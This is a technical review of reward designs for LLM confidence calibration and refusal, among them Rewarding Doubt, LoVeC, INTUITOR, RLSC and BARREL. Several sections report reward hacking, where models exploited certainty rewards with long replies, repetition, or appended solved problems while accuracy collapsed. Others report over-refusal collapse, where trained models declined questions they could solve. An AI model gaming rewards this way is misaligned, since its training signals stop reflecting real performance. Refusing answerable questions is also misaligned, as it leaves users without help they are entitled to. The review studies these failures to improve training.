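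When the estimate is the first argument, as in the identity above, the divergence is still usable if the estimate is 0 or 1. For example, if all eight replies in a group are wrong, the divergence is −log(1 − c), which is infinite only at c = 1. Errors in the estimate also average out, so the best stated confidence is still p.

When the estimated success rate is the second argument of the KL divergence, the formula divides by it, so an estimate of 0 makes the divergence infinite for every confidence above 0. This happens in 43% of groups of eight for question C. For question A, the estimate is 1 equally often, which makes the divergence infinite for every confidence below 1. Clipping the estimate keeps the divergence finite but introduces a bias. For C, whose true success rate is 10%, the best confidence would be about 5% with a clipping point of 0.01 and 2% with a clipping point of 0.001.

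With a group estimate, the confidence also describes the model's success rate on the question rather than the chance that a particular answer is right. Suppose the model answers question B with 1921 in some replies and 1934 in others. The share of correct replies sets the same confidence target for both years. Scoring each reply by its own outcome lets the model learn to state higher confidence in one year than in the other, if it can tell which is more likely to be right.

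### Training only the confidence: Rewarding Doubt

*Rewarding Doubt* used the logarithmic score to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with PPO on TriviaQA. The model first answered a question without any supporting documents, then generated a confidence in its answer. Training held the answer fixed and updated the model only on the confidence tokens, so the model couldn't increase its reward by changing its answer. Accuracy was 63.1% both before and after training.

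| Source of the confidence on TriviaQA | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated by the untrained model | 0.346 | 0.586 |
| Average token probability | 0.316 | 0.780 |
| Agreement among ten sampled replies | 0.113 | 0.821 |
| Separate classifier reading the model's activations | 0.019 | 0.817 |
| Stated after training with the logarithmic score | 0.023 | 0.859 |

The untrained model's confidence scores were mostly 8 or higher, while the trained model's covered more of the scale. The most informative comparison is with the classifier, which learned to predict correctness from the model's internal activations. Its success implies that the untrained model already contained much of the information missing from its stated confidence. After training with the logarithmic score, the model's stated confidence reflected that information, with nearly the same calibration as the classifier and a better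 ranking of right answers over wrong ones.

Other models were less well calibrated after training. AUROC reached about 0.91 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.89 for Qwen2.5-7B, but ECE fell only to 0.15 and 0.13. An ideal learner would have reached zero ECE on the training questions, so a reward that is highest for honest confidence doesn't guarantee that training will produce it. The classifier had a lower ECE than the trained model in all four additional comparisons.

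*Rewarding Doubt* also trained a model on QAMPARI, where each question has several right answers, and the model stated a confidence for each answer it gave. ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.08 or 0.11, and AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.69 or 0.73, depending on which of two tables in the paper is used.

The TriviaQA-trained model was also tested on multiple-choice questions it had not trained on. On medical questions (MedQA), ECE fell from the untrained model's 0.45 to 0.11, and AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.66. On CommonsenseQA, AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64, but ECE barely changed, from 0.28 to 0.29. Some ability to rank answers by confidence therefore carried over to both datasets, but the model's overall level of confidence happened to fit only the MedQA questions. The classifier transferred worse, with an AUROC of 0.55 on MedQA and 0.54 on CommonsenseQA.

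### Scoring every sentence: LoVeC

A single confidence is of little use for a paragraph that mixes true and false statements. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVEC*, trained models to write a number from 0 to 10 after each sentence. A checker gives each sentence a factuality rating f between 0 and 1, and the core of the reward is the average over the sentences of

f log c + (1 − f) log(1 − c)

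This is the logarithmic score with a rating in place of a right-or-wrong label, and it equals −H(f) − KL(f, c). The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the expected rating. A stated confidence of 5 can therefore mean that a sentence is half right or that it has an even chance of being entirely right, so the number isn't strictly a probability.

The main version uses GRPO, with a frozen copy of the model as the checker. The checker gets search results or similar evidence that the model being trained does not. A second version uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of replies. The two replies contain the same sentences, but the preferred one uses the checker's ratings as its confidences and the other uses random wrong numbers.

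The code in Zhang and colleagues' paper differs somewhat from the pure score. It clips confidence at one in a million, raises the rescaled reward to the power 1.5, and adds a small bonus for accurate sentences. If each sentence were wholly right or wholly wrong, the exponent would lower the ideal confidence for question C from 10% to about 8%. On the 11-point scale, the best choices for A, B and C would still be 9, 4 and 1.

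Unlike *Rewarding Doubt*, the GRPO version trains the sentences as well as the confidences. Under the printed code, a plainly false sentence with a confidence of 0 earns a reward of about 31.6, and a true one with a confidence of 10 earns about 33.1. This gives the model only a weak incentive to write true sentences, but Zhang and colleagues found no sign that it exploited this. Its average factuality was 0.72 before training and 0.73 after, and its replies stayed about the same length.

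Their main test set, WildHallu, contains descriptions of people, places and things that users had asked chatbots about. To compare methods on the same text, they asked each model to add confidences to fixed descriptions. The figures below are for Llama 3 8B. ECE-M is a version of ECE for ratings between 0 and 1, and rank correlation measures how well the confidences order the sentences by factuality.

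| Method | Brier score | ECE-M | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.108 | 0.060 | 0.09 |
| Supervised training | 0.091 | 0.152 | 0.51 |
| LoVeC with GRPO | 0.057 | 0.025 | 0.57 |
| LoVeC with DPO | 0.060 | 0.050 | 0.60 |
| LUQ | 0.145 | 0.215 | 0.57 |

LUQ samples several replies and measures how much they agree. It ranks sentences as well as the GRPO model does, so GRPO's gains are in calibration and speed. When the models wrote their own descriptions, LoVeC took about a twentieth of the time LUQ did, because it needs only one reply. Some calibration gap is expected, since LUQ does not adjust its agreement score to match the checker's ratings. The logarithmic reward also gave lower errors than the squared-error and linear versions, even on the Brier score, which is itself a squared error.

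Each sentence's confidence score depends partly on the scores of earlier sentences. When Zhang and colleagues hid those earlier scores, the GRPO model's rank correlation fell from 0.57 to 0.43.

*LoVeC* also tested transfer to short answers on TriviaQA, where its GRPO model had an ECE of 0.063 and an AUROC of 0.69. *Rewarding Doubt* reached an AUROC of 0.86, but it had the advantage of training on 174,000 examples from TriviaQA itself, whereas *LoVeC* used about 5,600 from WildHallu. Agreement between sampled replies, which needs no training, also did better than the GRPO model, with an AUROC of 0.73.

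### Rewarding certainty without reference answers

The second kind of KL-based reward needs neither a reference answer nor a checker. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, proposed INTUITOR, which runs GRPO with *self-certainty* as the only reward. At each position in a reply, the model gives every token v in its vocabulary a probability π(v). Self-certainty is the average over positions of

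KL(uniform, π) = −(1/V) × Σ log(V × π(v))

where V is the size of the vocabulary and the sum runs over all its tokens. If a vocabulary had four words with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the value at one position would be 0.43. With 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 it would be 2.08, and with four equal probabilities it would be 0. The result is the same whichever word is true.

All words count equally in the sum, so self-certainty depends heavily on how little probability the model gives unlikely words, and it has no upper limit. Reversing the distributions gives KL(π, uniform) = log V − H(π). Minimizing entropy therefore also moves the model away from uniform, but this divergence cannot exceed log V. The RENT method in *Maximizing confidence alone improves reasoning* (Prabhudesai et al., 2025) rewards low entropy.

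Self-certainty at a position depends on the text before that position, not on the word the model then picks. If two short factual answers first differ in the year they name, their rewards can differ only because of how predictable the text after the year is.

*Confidence Is All You Need* (Li, Skripkin and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler objective called RLSC. It is the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible replies, which equals the chance that two independently sampled replies are identical. The sum reaches its maximum of 1 when all the probability is on one reply, whether that reply is right or wrong.

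Suppose each reply is just an answer, and the model divides its probability as follows.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Most common false answer | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Another false answer | none | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Chance that two replies agree | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Right answer after full sharpening | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A gradient step raises an answer's logit (the raw score behind its probability) if that probability is above the chance of agreement, and lowers the logit otherwise. On question C, only the false answer, at 0.6, is above 0.46, so training strengthens it and suppresses the right answer. Repeated updates eventually make the model certain on all three questions. Rewards for self-certainty and low entropy also push the model towards certainty on all three, because neither reward depends on whether the answer is true.

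Sharpening can still increase accuracy. In the table, average accuracy rises from 47% to 67% because the most common answer to B happens to be correct. Majority voting over sampled replies, from which Li and colleagues derived their objective, works for the same reason. But if the model had put the remaining 0.6 probability for B on a single false answer, accuracy on B would fall to 0 and average accuracy to 33%. In either case, the model would lose its initial uncertainty about B and C.

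### Reported gains

Zhao and colleagues trained mostly on the MATH problems. The table gives percentages of correct answers for Qwen2.5-3B.

| Test | Untrained | GRPO with reference answers | INTUITOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.4 | 63.6 | 61.2 |
| GSM8K | 67.3 | 82.6 | 79.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (writing programs) | 9.3 | 8.5 | 15.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 37.7 | 40.3 | 37.9 |

INTUITOR came close to ordinary GRPO in mathematics and beat it at programming. It gained 0.2 points on MMLU-Pro, the closest of these tests to a measure of factual knowledge. Some of the improvement on the other tests came from learning to reply sensibly to a chat prompt. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote repetitive nonsense before training, and its GSM8K score rose from 0.2% to 71.1% once it was trained.

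INTUITOR also uses the ordinary KL penalty, which here works against the reward. Without the penalty, accuracy fell from 15.3% to 8.1% on LiveCodeBench but changed by less than two points on MATH500.

Zhao and colleagues found that self-certainty separated correct from incorrect responses on MATH500 better after training with INTUITOR than with GRPO. However, self-certainty also rose overall, and confidence can rank responses better without being calibrated.

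RLSC produced larger gains after 10 or 20 training steps on the 2024 AIME problems. Li and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 rose from 51.4% to 72.6%. They say the original model "often fails to function properly" in their evaluation, so part of the gain may be recovery from a bad setup. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the 7B model's score rose from 21.4% to 24.1% and the 1.5B model's fell from 19.2% to 15.8%. All four GPQA scores are below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, so they are poor evidence about the models' knowledge.

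It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the objective. RLSC weights each sampled reply by its probability, and one variant adds a constant of 0.1 to that weight. A 500-token reply with an average token probability of 0.95 has a total probability of less than one in a billion. The constant then makes up nearly all of the weight, so long replies count about equally however confident the model was.

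### When certainty rises and accuracy falls

A reward that increases with certainty can keep rising after the model has stopped improving. When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to minimize entropy, it ended up repeating one character regardless of the prompt. On the 3B model, entropy minimization at first did as well as INTUITOR, but accuracy then declined steadily. They also tried using the average log-probability of a reply's tokens, which is the logarithm of ConfClip's confidence measure, as the only reward. The 1.5B model exploited it by writing overly long replies, and training became unstable.

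INTUITOR was stable in the main experiments but sensitive to the setup. When a fixed copy of the original model calculated the self-certainty, the trained model learned after about 100 updates to append an already solved problem to its answer, and accuracy collapsed. Calculating self-certainty with the current model prevented this. Training also failed on the 7B and 14B models with the original settings, until Zhao and colleagues simplified the prompt, lowered the learning rate and sampled more replies.

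Later runs suggest that using the current model isn't enough protection. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports training Qwen3-1.7B with INTUITOR on MATH. Between steps 30 and 80, average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5 while validation accuracy fell from 73.4% to zero. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy also fell to zero. In one reply after the decline, the model repeatedly checked its list of the divisors of 284 but left out 142, although it had already calculated 284/2 = 142. That reply had higher self-certainty than the one from the best checkpoint.

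This can happen partly because the score is an average, so a few very certain stretches of text can raise it even when the reply's crucial step is wrong. GRPO may then reinforce that reply. When Lu and colleagues rewarded only the most certain tenth of tokens, accuracy rose quickly and later fell sharply. Rewarding only the least certain tenth preserved more of the early gain, and final accuracy was about 60%.

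These runs show that INTUITOR can collapse, but not how often it does, because Lu and colleagues were promoting a rival method and their models had at most 3 billion parameters. In a shorter experiment, they saw accuracy fall only from 69.7% to 62.7%. Even at INTUITOR's best checkpoints, scores on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, changed by only −1.0 to +1.1 points across the three models they trained.

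## A middle reward for saying "I don't know": BARREL

ConfClip and the certainty rewards give a model no reason to decline a question. BARREL, which Yang and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, gives it a reason by scoring a refusal higher than a wrong answer. The reward is 1 for a right answer, −0.5 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer.

### Two faults in the reasoning

BARREL is meant for reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Yang and colleagues found two common patterns in wrong answers to factual questions. In *last-minute guessing*, the model considers possibilities at length without settling on one, then abruptly commits to a guess. Asked for the colour of the liqueur Parfait d'Amour, a model went back and forth between golden, yellowish and clear, wrote that it wasn't sure, and answered "golden". In *second-thought spiraling*,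 the model reaches the right answer and then rejects it. Asked who composed *Turandot*, the same model considered Puccini, questioned whether he had written it, and chose Prokofiev.

Yang and colleagues manually sorted 50 wrong replies from each of three models. Of the 150 replies, 78 were last-minute guesses and 49 were second-thought spirals. In most of the others, the model started from a false assumption and then wrongly confirmed it.

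Wrong replies also tend to be longer than right ones. Across five models, they were between 33% and 137% longer on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Yang and colleagues call this "factual overthinking". But the extra length doesn't necessarily cause the errors, since a model may write more about questions it finds hard.

### From labelled questions to a three-level reward

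Training begins with an estimate of what the model already knows. The model answers each question several times under several different prompts, and the question counts as known if even one answer is right. This test is generous. With eight samples, question B would count as known 98% of the time and question C 57% of the time, although the model gets C wrong nine times in ten. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method mislabels some questions, for example when a model switches between two specific answers.

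The model is then trained, with supervision, on reasoning written by GPT-4. For a known question, the reasoning starts from the right answer and its evidence, compares some alternatives and confirms the first choice. For an unknown one, it weighs several candidates, finds no good evidence for any of them and ends with "Sorry, I don't know". The prompt instructs GPT-4 to pretend that it doesn't know the answer and never to mention it. In an example about where Meta has its headquarters, the reasoning considers New York, Houston and Seattle before ending in a refusal. The model therefore learns what a careful search looks like from GPT-4's text, which is not the same as learning to consult its own memory. One of the models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B ("Llama-8B" below), was trained on 2,400 examples with answers and 800 with refusals.

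The last stage is GRPO with eight replies per question. For Llama-8B, it uses 3,600 questions, with two known questions for every unknown one. The known and unknown labels only set this ratio and don't affect the reward, because a program can give 1 if the answer matches the reference, −0.5 if the reply contains a refusal phrase, and −1 otherwise.

### The answering threshold

If an answer is right with probability p, answering pays better than refusing when

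p × right + (1 − p) × wrong > refusal

where the words stand for the three rewards. Solving for p gives the answering threshold:

p > (refusal − wrong) ÷ (right − wrong)

For BARREL, this is (−0.5 + 1) ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.25.

| | A (p = 0.9) | B (p = 0.4) | C (p = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward for answering | 0.80 | −0.20 | −0.80 |
| Reward for refusing | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Better choice | Answer | Answer | Refuse |

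The model should answer B even though answering loses reward on average, because refusing loses more. Adding 0.5 to all three rewards and dividing by 1.5 turns them into 1, 0 and −1/3, which matches Kalai and colleagues' explicit penalty for a threshold of 0.25.

With the other two rewards fixed at 1 and −1, the refusal reward alone sets the threshold.

| Refusal reward | Answering threshold | Questions worth answering |
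|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | A, B and C |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | A and B |
| 0 | 0.5 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | A |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | None |

*TIAR* (2026) derives the same threshold of 0.5 for TruthRL, a method that gives refusals a reward of 0. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trace the underlying rule to a 1970 paper by Chow.

An ideal learner under BARREL only has to know whether its chance of answering a question correctly is above or below 0.25. It should answer both A and B, so it gains nothing by telling them apart, and its replies need not distinguish an answer with a 30% chance of being right from one with a 99% chance. Someone who wants only answers that are more likely right than wrong therefore can't filter out B. Changing the refusal reward to 0 would make the learner refuse B, but that would take another training run, and the replies still wouldn't show how confident the learner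 is in each answer.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed reward ties the model to one threshold. They suggest stating the refusal reward in the prompt during training, so that a single model could learn to follow many thresholds. But according to *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), one group had already trained a model with the threshold in the prompt and found that the threshold hardly affected its decisions. Another group's model had responded only weakly to a stated penalty.

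### How GRPO applies the threshold

GRPO compares the replies in a group and has no access to p. A refusal gets a positive advantage exactly when the group's attempted answers have an average reward below −0.5, which happens when fewer than a quarter of them are right.

Take a group of eight with two refusals and six attempts.

| Right answers among six attempts | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a refusal | Advantage of a wrong answer |
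|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1 | +2.50 | +0.19 | −0.58 |
| 2 | +1.68 | −0.15 | −0.76 |

Six attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. On question B, 23% of groups of six contain at most one right answer, so they push the model towards refusing a question it should answer. On question C, which it should refuse, 11% of groups contain at least two right answers and push it towards answering.

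When every attempted answer in a group is wrong, a refusal gets an advantage of +1.73 whether its reward is −0.9 or +0.9, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the gap between the rewards for refusing and for answering wrongly. These groups therefore push the model strongly towards refusing. Averaged over all possible groups with two refusals, training starts to favour answering at a success rate of about 0.33 instead of 0.25. Bottman and Oblomkov, who leave out the division in their own runs, note that it moves the threshold. The best choices for A, B and C stay the same, but GRPO would discourage answering a question with a success rate of 0.3, even though answering it has the higher expected reward.

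### Results on three sets of questions

Yang and colleagues trained Llama-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B ("Qwen-7B") and Qwen3-8B. They tested each model on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), SciQ (school science) and NQ-Open (questions typed into Google), with no documents to consult. The table gives average percentages over the three sets. For Qwen3-8B and for the untrained and supervised-only versions of Qwen-7B, truthfulness and refusal rate were calculated for this report from accuracy and reliability.

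| Model and training | Accuracy | Truthfulness | Refusal rate | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, untrained | 28.1 | 28.3 | 0.2 | 28.3 |
| Llama-8B, prompted to refuse if unsure | 28.1 | 30.9 | 2.7 | 30.8 |
| Llama-8B, distilled from R1 | 38.4 | 39.3 | 0.9 | 39.3 |
| Llama-8B, plain GRPO | 47.2 | 47.5 | 0.3 | 47.5 |
| Llama-8B, BARREL supervised stage only | 31.9 | 49.8 | 17.9 | 46.6 |
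| Llama-8B, full BARREL | 40.7 | 70.4 | 29.7 | 61.6 |
| Qwen-7B, untrained | 18.1 | 18.8 | 0.7 | 18.8 |
| Qwen-7B, BARREL supervised stage only | 20.5 | 38.8 | 18.3 | 35.5 |
| Qwen-7B, full BARREL | 28.3 | 74.5 | 46.2 | 53.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 42.0 | 42.4 | 0.4 | 42.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, BARREL supervised stage only | 37.7 | 52.9 | 15.2 | 50.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, full BARREL | 50.5 | 80.4 | 29.9 | 71.5 |

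Yang and colleagues report in their abstract that BARREL raised Llama-8B's reliability from 39.33% to 61.48% (61.58% in the results table). The 39.33% figure is for a model they had trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. The untrained model's reliability was 28%, so the gain over it is 33 points instead of 22.

Plain GRPO is the more useful comparison because it isolates what BARREL adds to ordinary reinforcement learning. On Llama-8B, BARREL answered fewer questions correctly than plain GRPO (40.70% against 47.23%), but it also answered fewer incorrectly (29.6% against 52.5%). When the BARREL model answered, it was right 58% of the time, compared with 47% for plain GRPO. On Qwen3-8B, the two methods were almost equally accurate, so BARREL lost almost no right answers by refusing.

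Whether BARREL's extra refusals on Llama-8B were worthwhile depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with a refusal. BARREL refused an additional 29.4% of the questions compared with plain GRPO and lost right answers on 6.5%, or about 22 right answers for every 100 extra refusals. Under its own reward, the break-even point is 25. An ideal learner would have lost far fewer, because it would refuse only questions it had less than a 25% chance of getting right, and for many of those the chance would be much lower. An appendix also gives plain GRPO an accuracy of 50.5% on the same model. By that figure, BARREL lost 33 right answers per 100 extra refusals and would earn less than plain GRPO on these test questions, even under its own reward. For a user who needs an answer to be at least 50% likely to be right, the extra refusals are worthwhile by either figure.

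The decision to refuse is also unstable for some questions. When Yang and colleagues sampled four replies to each question, the BARREL models switched between answering and refusing on 19% of questions for Llama-8B, 17% for Qwen-7B and 15% for Qwen3-8B. They compare these rates with a different measure, how often the original models switched between right and wrong answers, which was 32% for Llama-8B.

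### What each part of the training contributes

For Llama-8B, the appendix separates the effect of the supervised stage from that of the refusal reward. "No refusal reward" means a refusal earned the same reward as a wrong answer.

| Supervised stage | GRPO | Accuracy | Refusal rate | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No refusal reward | 50.5 | 0.0 | 50.5 |
| No | Refusal reward of −0.5 | 49.9 | 3.0 | 52.8 |
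| Yes | None | 31.9 | 17.9 | 46.6 |
| Yes | No refusal reward | 48.9 | 0.9 | 49.8 |
| Yes | Refusal reward of −0.5 | 40.7 | 29.7 | 61.6 |

The fourth row shows that GRPO without a refusal reward can also nearly stop a model from refusing, which couldn't be tested with the plain GRPO run. The model refused 17.9% of questions after the supervised stage but only 0.9% after GRPO, as expected with a threshold of 0.

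The refusal reward did little without the supervised stage, because GRPO can only reinforce replies that the model already writes. If a model refuses 0.2% of the time on every question, only 1.6% of groups of eight replies contain a refusal, compared with 79% at a refusal rate of 17.9%.

Supervised training alone wasn't enough either. When Yang and colleagues raised the proportion of known questions in the supervised data, accuracy went up but truthfulness went down. The sum of accuracy and mistaken refusals stayed nearly constant, so the accuracy gain came from refusing fewer questions the models could answer, not from better recall. GRPO improved both accuracy and truthfulness. From the supervised stage to the end of training, Llama-8B's correct answers rose from 31.9% to 40.7% of questions, and its refusals from 17.9% to 29.7%.

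The style of the supervised reasoning seems to matter less. In another version, GPT-4 rewrote the model's own failed reasoning instead of composing new text. This version's reliability was 5 points lower after supervised training but slightly higher after GRPO, at 63.2%. There is also little evidence that reducing second-thought spiraling made the model more accurate. With no refusal reward, GRPO reached 50.5% accuracy starting from the original model and 48.9% starting from the model trained on the constructed reasoning. The supervised stage appears to help mainly by producing refusals for GRPO to train on.

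### Setting the refusal reward too high

Yang and colleagues report that too large a refusal reward makes a model refuse too often. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, give figures for a similar reward, which also gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. They trained two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen3-4B, on multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams, without a supervised stage.

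| Refusal reward | Answering threshold | Granite refusals | Qwen refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 100% | 41% |

The first row matches the formula's prediction. With four options, a random guess is right a quarter of the time, so a refusal reward of −0.5 never makes refusing the better choice. The last row doesn't match. Before training, Granite answered 47% of the questions correctly, and for some of them its chance of being right was presumably above the 0.65 threshold, but after training it refused those too. If a model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and the threshold is above its average accuracy, its best option is to refuse everything. Qwen3-4B, which started at 67.5%, still answered more than half the questions. The test set had only about 100 questions, so small differences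 in the table mean little.

Bottman and Oblomkov found the same all-or-nothing behaviour on school mathematics. Their trained models refused either almost nothing or almost everything, including problems they had always solved. This may be partly because "I don't know" is the same reply to every question, so an update that makes it more likely on one question can make it more likely on the rest.

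Jha and colleagues also confirm that a supervised stage is needed when questions aren't multiple choice. Granite almost never refused competition mathematics problems before training, and training with a refusal reward of −0.25 didn't change that. After supervised training taught it to refuse problems it had got wrong, it refused 5% of problems with a refusal reward of −0.95, 44% at −0.5 and 96% at 0. The original model had solved about half of the problems, so at 0 the trained model was refusing many that it could have solved.

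### Filtering the answers of a plainly trained model

A simpler alternative is to leave the reward unchanged and replace doubtful answers with "I don't know" after training. Yang and colleagues tried this on models trained with plain GRPO, measuring confidence in two ways. They asked the model to state its confidence, and they used a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. For each measure, they chose the cut-off that gave the best trade-off between accuracy and truthfulness, which was 0.8 for stated confidence and 0.4 for the probe.

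BARREL beat both. On Qwen3-8B, for instance, its reliability was 71.5%, compared with 58.9% for the probe. But the filters seem weaker than they could have been. The probe's AUROC on Llama-8B was 0.53, barely better than chance, whereas the classifier in *Rewarding Doubt* reached 0.82 on TriviaQA with a different 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

The stated confidence had a respectable AUROC of 0.72, yet filtering by it on TriviaQA lost more right answers than discarding the same number of answers at random would have. Right answers fell from 53.8% to 45.3% of questions, and wrong ones only from 45.7% to 43.6%. Asking for a confidence may have changed the answers, in which case the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering. A better test would apply a well-trained confidence estimate to unchanged answers.

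### Unfamiliar questions and mathematics

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the models would refuse other kinds of question. On 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, Llama-8B and Qwen-7B had an accuracy of only about 3%, and after BARREL training they refused most of them. On 500 questions with no definite answer, such as matters of taste or open scientific problems, they refused over 96%. A model that refused everything would score 100% on the second test and close to the ideal on the first, so these results are encouraging only when read with the accuracy figures above, which show that the models still answer many questions.

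Refusal training could also have made the models give up on long mathematical problems, but their accuracy changed little on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Llama-8B fell from 81.8% to 81.0%, and Qwen-7B rose from 85.6% to 86.8%. The Llama result is less informative because Yang and colleagues added mathematics problems to that model's training data. They mention no such addition for Qwen-7B.

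### String matching as the judge

A program marks an answer as right if its text matches any of the reference answers. Yang and colleagues compared the program's verdicts with human judgement on 100 replies and found 88% agreement, the same as for GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts. With so few replies, the true rate could plausibly be from about 80% to 93%.

The matcher's error rate, near 12%, is larger than the 6.5-point difference in accuracy between plain GRPO and BARREL on Llama-8B. The errors largely cancel out if the matcher makes the same mistakes on both models, but not if one kind of training also teaches the model to phrase its answers more like the references. Some of the references are also strange. For a question whose answer is *My Fair Lady*, the accepted answers include "enry iggins" and "i m ordinary man", so a model could get credit for naming a song.

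The same matcher supplies the training reward, so its mistakes shift the effective threshold for answering. Suppose it rejects 12% of right answers because of their wording and accepts no wrong ones. A question that the model gets right 28% of the time is then marked right just under 25% of the time, and refusing becomes the better choice. If the matcher instead accepts some wrong answers, the model learns to answer questions it should refuse.

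### A metric that favours refusing

BARREL's headline measure is reliability, which equals accuracy + r(1 − r), where r is the refusal rate. For Llama-8B, BARREL scores 14.1 points higher than plain GRPO on this measure. Its accuracy is 6.5 points lower and its refusal term is 20.6 points higher, so the whole lead comes from refusing more.

Random refusals would account for about half of BARREL's lead in reliability over the plain GRPO model. Randomly replacing the GRPO model's answers with refusals until it refused 29.7% of questions, as often as BARREL does, would lower its accuracy to about 33% but raise its reliability from 47.5% to about 54%. BARREL's accuracy at that refusal rate was 40.7%, so it chose which questions to refuse clearly better than chance, and this accounts for the other half of its lead.

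Qwen-7B benefits even more from the metric because its 46% refusal rate is close to the 50% at which the refusal term peaks. Yang and colleagues do report accuracy and truthfulness alongside reliability, so readers can work out the trade-off.

BARREL also reports results from repeating the Llama-8B training with five random seeds. Reliability averaged 61.4% with a standard deviation of 1.0 points, so chance can't explain the lead over plain GRPO. Truthfulness averaged 69.3% but varied much more, with a standard deviation of 4.1 points, so runs with nearly the same reliability can differ noticeably in how many false answers they give.

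A more direct check is whether the model would have got the refused questions wrong. *BAPO* (2026), whose refusal reward changes with the question, approximates this by giving those questions to a model trained with plain GRPO and counting how many it gets wrong.

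## Refusal rewards that change with the question

BARREL's refusal reward sets one answering threshold for all of training, but the model's chance of getting a question right changes as it learns. Suppose the model gets question C right 10% of the time now and could reach 60% with practice, for example by learning to search better. In a group with two refusals and six attempts, all six attempts fail 53% of the time, and GRPO then gives each refusal an advantage of +1.73 and each attempt −0.58, which makes refusals more common. When only two of the eight replies are attempts, the chance that a group contains a right answer falls from 47% to 19%, so the model seldom produces the right answers it needs to improve and can end up refusing a question it could have learned to answer.

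### How refusing takes over

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, analyse this drift when a right answer earns 1, a refusal earns 0 and an error incurs a fixed penalty. If the model answers with probability P, the reward's average push on its tendency to answer is proportional to P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. The KL penalty's pull shrinks by the same factor, so it does little to bring a model that refuses nearly everything back to answering. Meanwhile, the model's average reward rises from below zero towards zero, so the training curve appears to show improvement.

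The collapse needs three conditions. Answering every question must lose reward on average, refusing must be one of the model's options during training, and the model must use shared parameters for easy and hard questions, so that learning to refuse the hard ones also makes it refuse the easy ones. The proofs cover simplified models, and Che and colleagues say an ordinary transformer falls outside them. But they reproduced the collapse in a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, which within ten updates stopped answering questions it could still solve. A 7-billion-parameter model eventually recovered, though they trained it only once.

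GRPO adds another distortion when attempts are rare. If a group has seven refusals and one attempt, the attempt gets an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the rewards were. Training on such groups therefore encourages answering only when p is above 0.5. Under BARREL's reward the model should answer question B (p = 0.4), but once it refuses B most of the time, training pushes it to refuse B even more.

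The model can avoid this drift if its accuracy rises above the threshold. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a model on school mathematics problems, with a penalty that made answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above 75%. The model initially got 70% of its attempted problems right, but it passed 75% within 40 updates and kept answering. With a threshold of 90%, accuracy reached only 80% in one run and 77% in another. Accuracy also rose under a much lower penalty, where the model hardly ever refused, so the rise didn't come only from skipping hard problems.

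### BAPO: suspending the refusal reward

*BAPO* is for models that search before they answer, alternating between reasoning and queries to a document collection. These models must learn to search well in addition to learning when to refuse, since a better query can turn a failure into a success. Training only for correctness also makes them refuse less often. On 80 test questions, a Qwen2.5-7B model told to refuse if it couldn't solve the question refused 19%, while a version that other researchers had trained only for correctness refused about 4%.

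In BAPO, a right answer earns up to 1, depending on how closely it matches the reference, and a wrong one earns about 0. A refusal earns 0.5 if no reply in its group is right, and 0 otherwise. This condition discourages refusal on questions like A, where some other reply is almost always right, but it didn't prevent early refusal on its own. In a trial with a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose less than under the ordinary reward because the model defaulted to "I don't know" on hard questions.

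The formula suggests why. Suppose k of the other seven replies are attempts, each correct with probability p. A refusal then earns 0.5 × (1 − p)^k on average, and an attempt earns p. With six other attempts, refusing has the higher average reward when p is below about 0.17. With only one, it does when p is below 0.33. The more the model refuses, the less likely it is that a right answer will cancel the reward for refusing.

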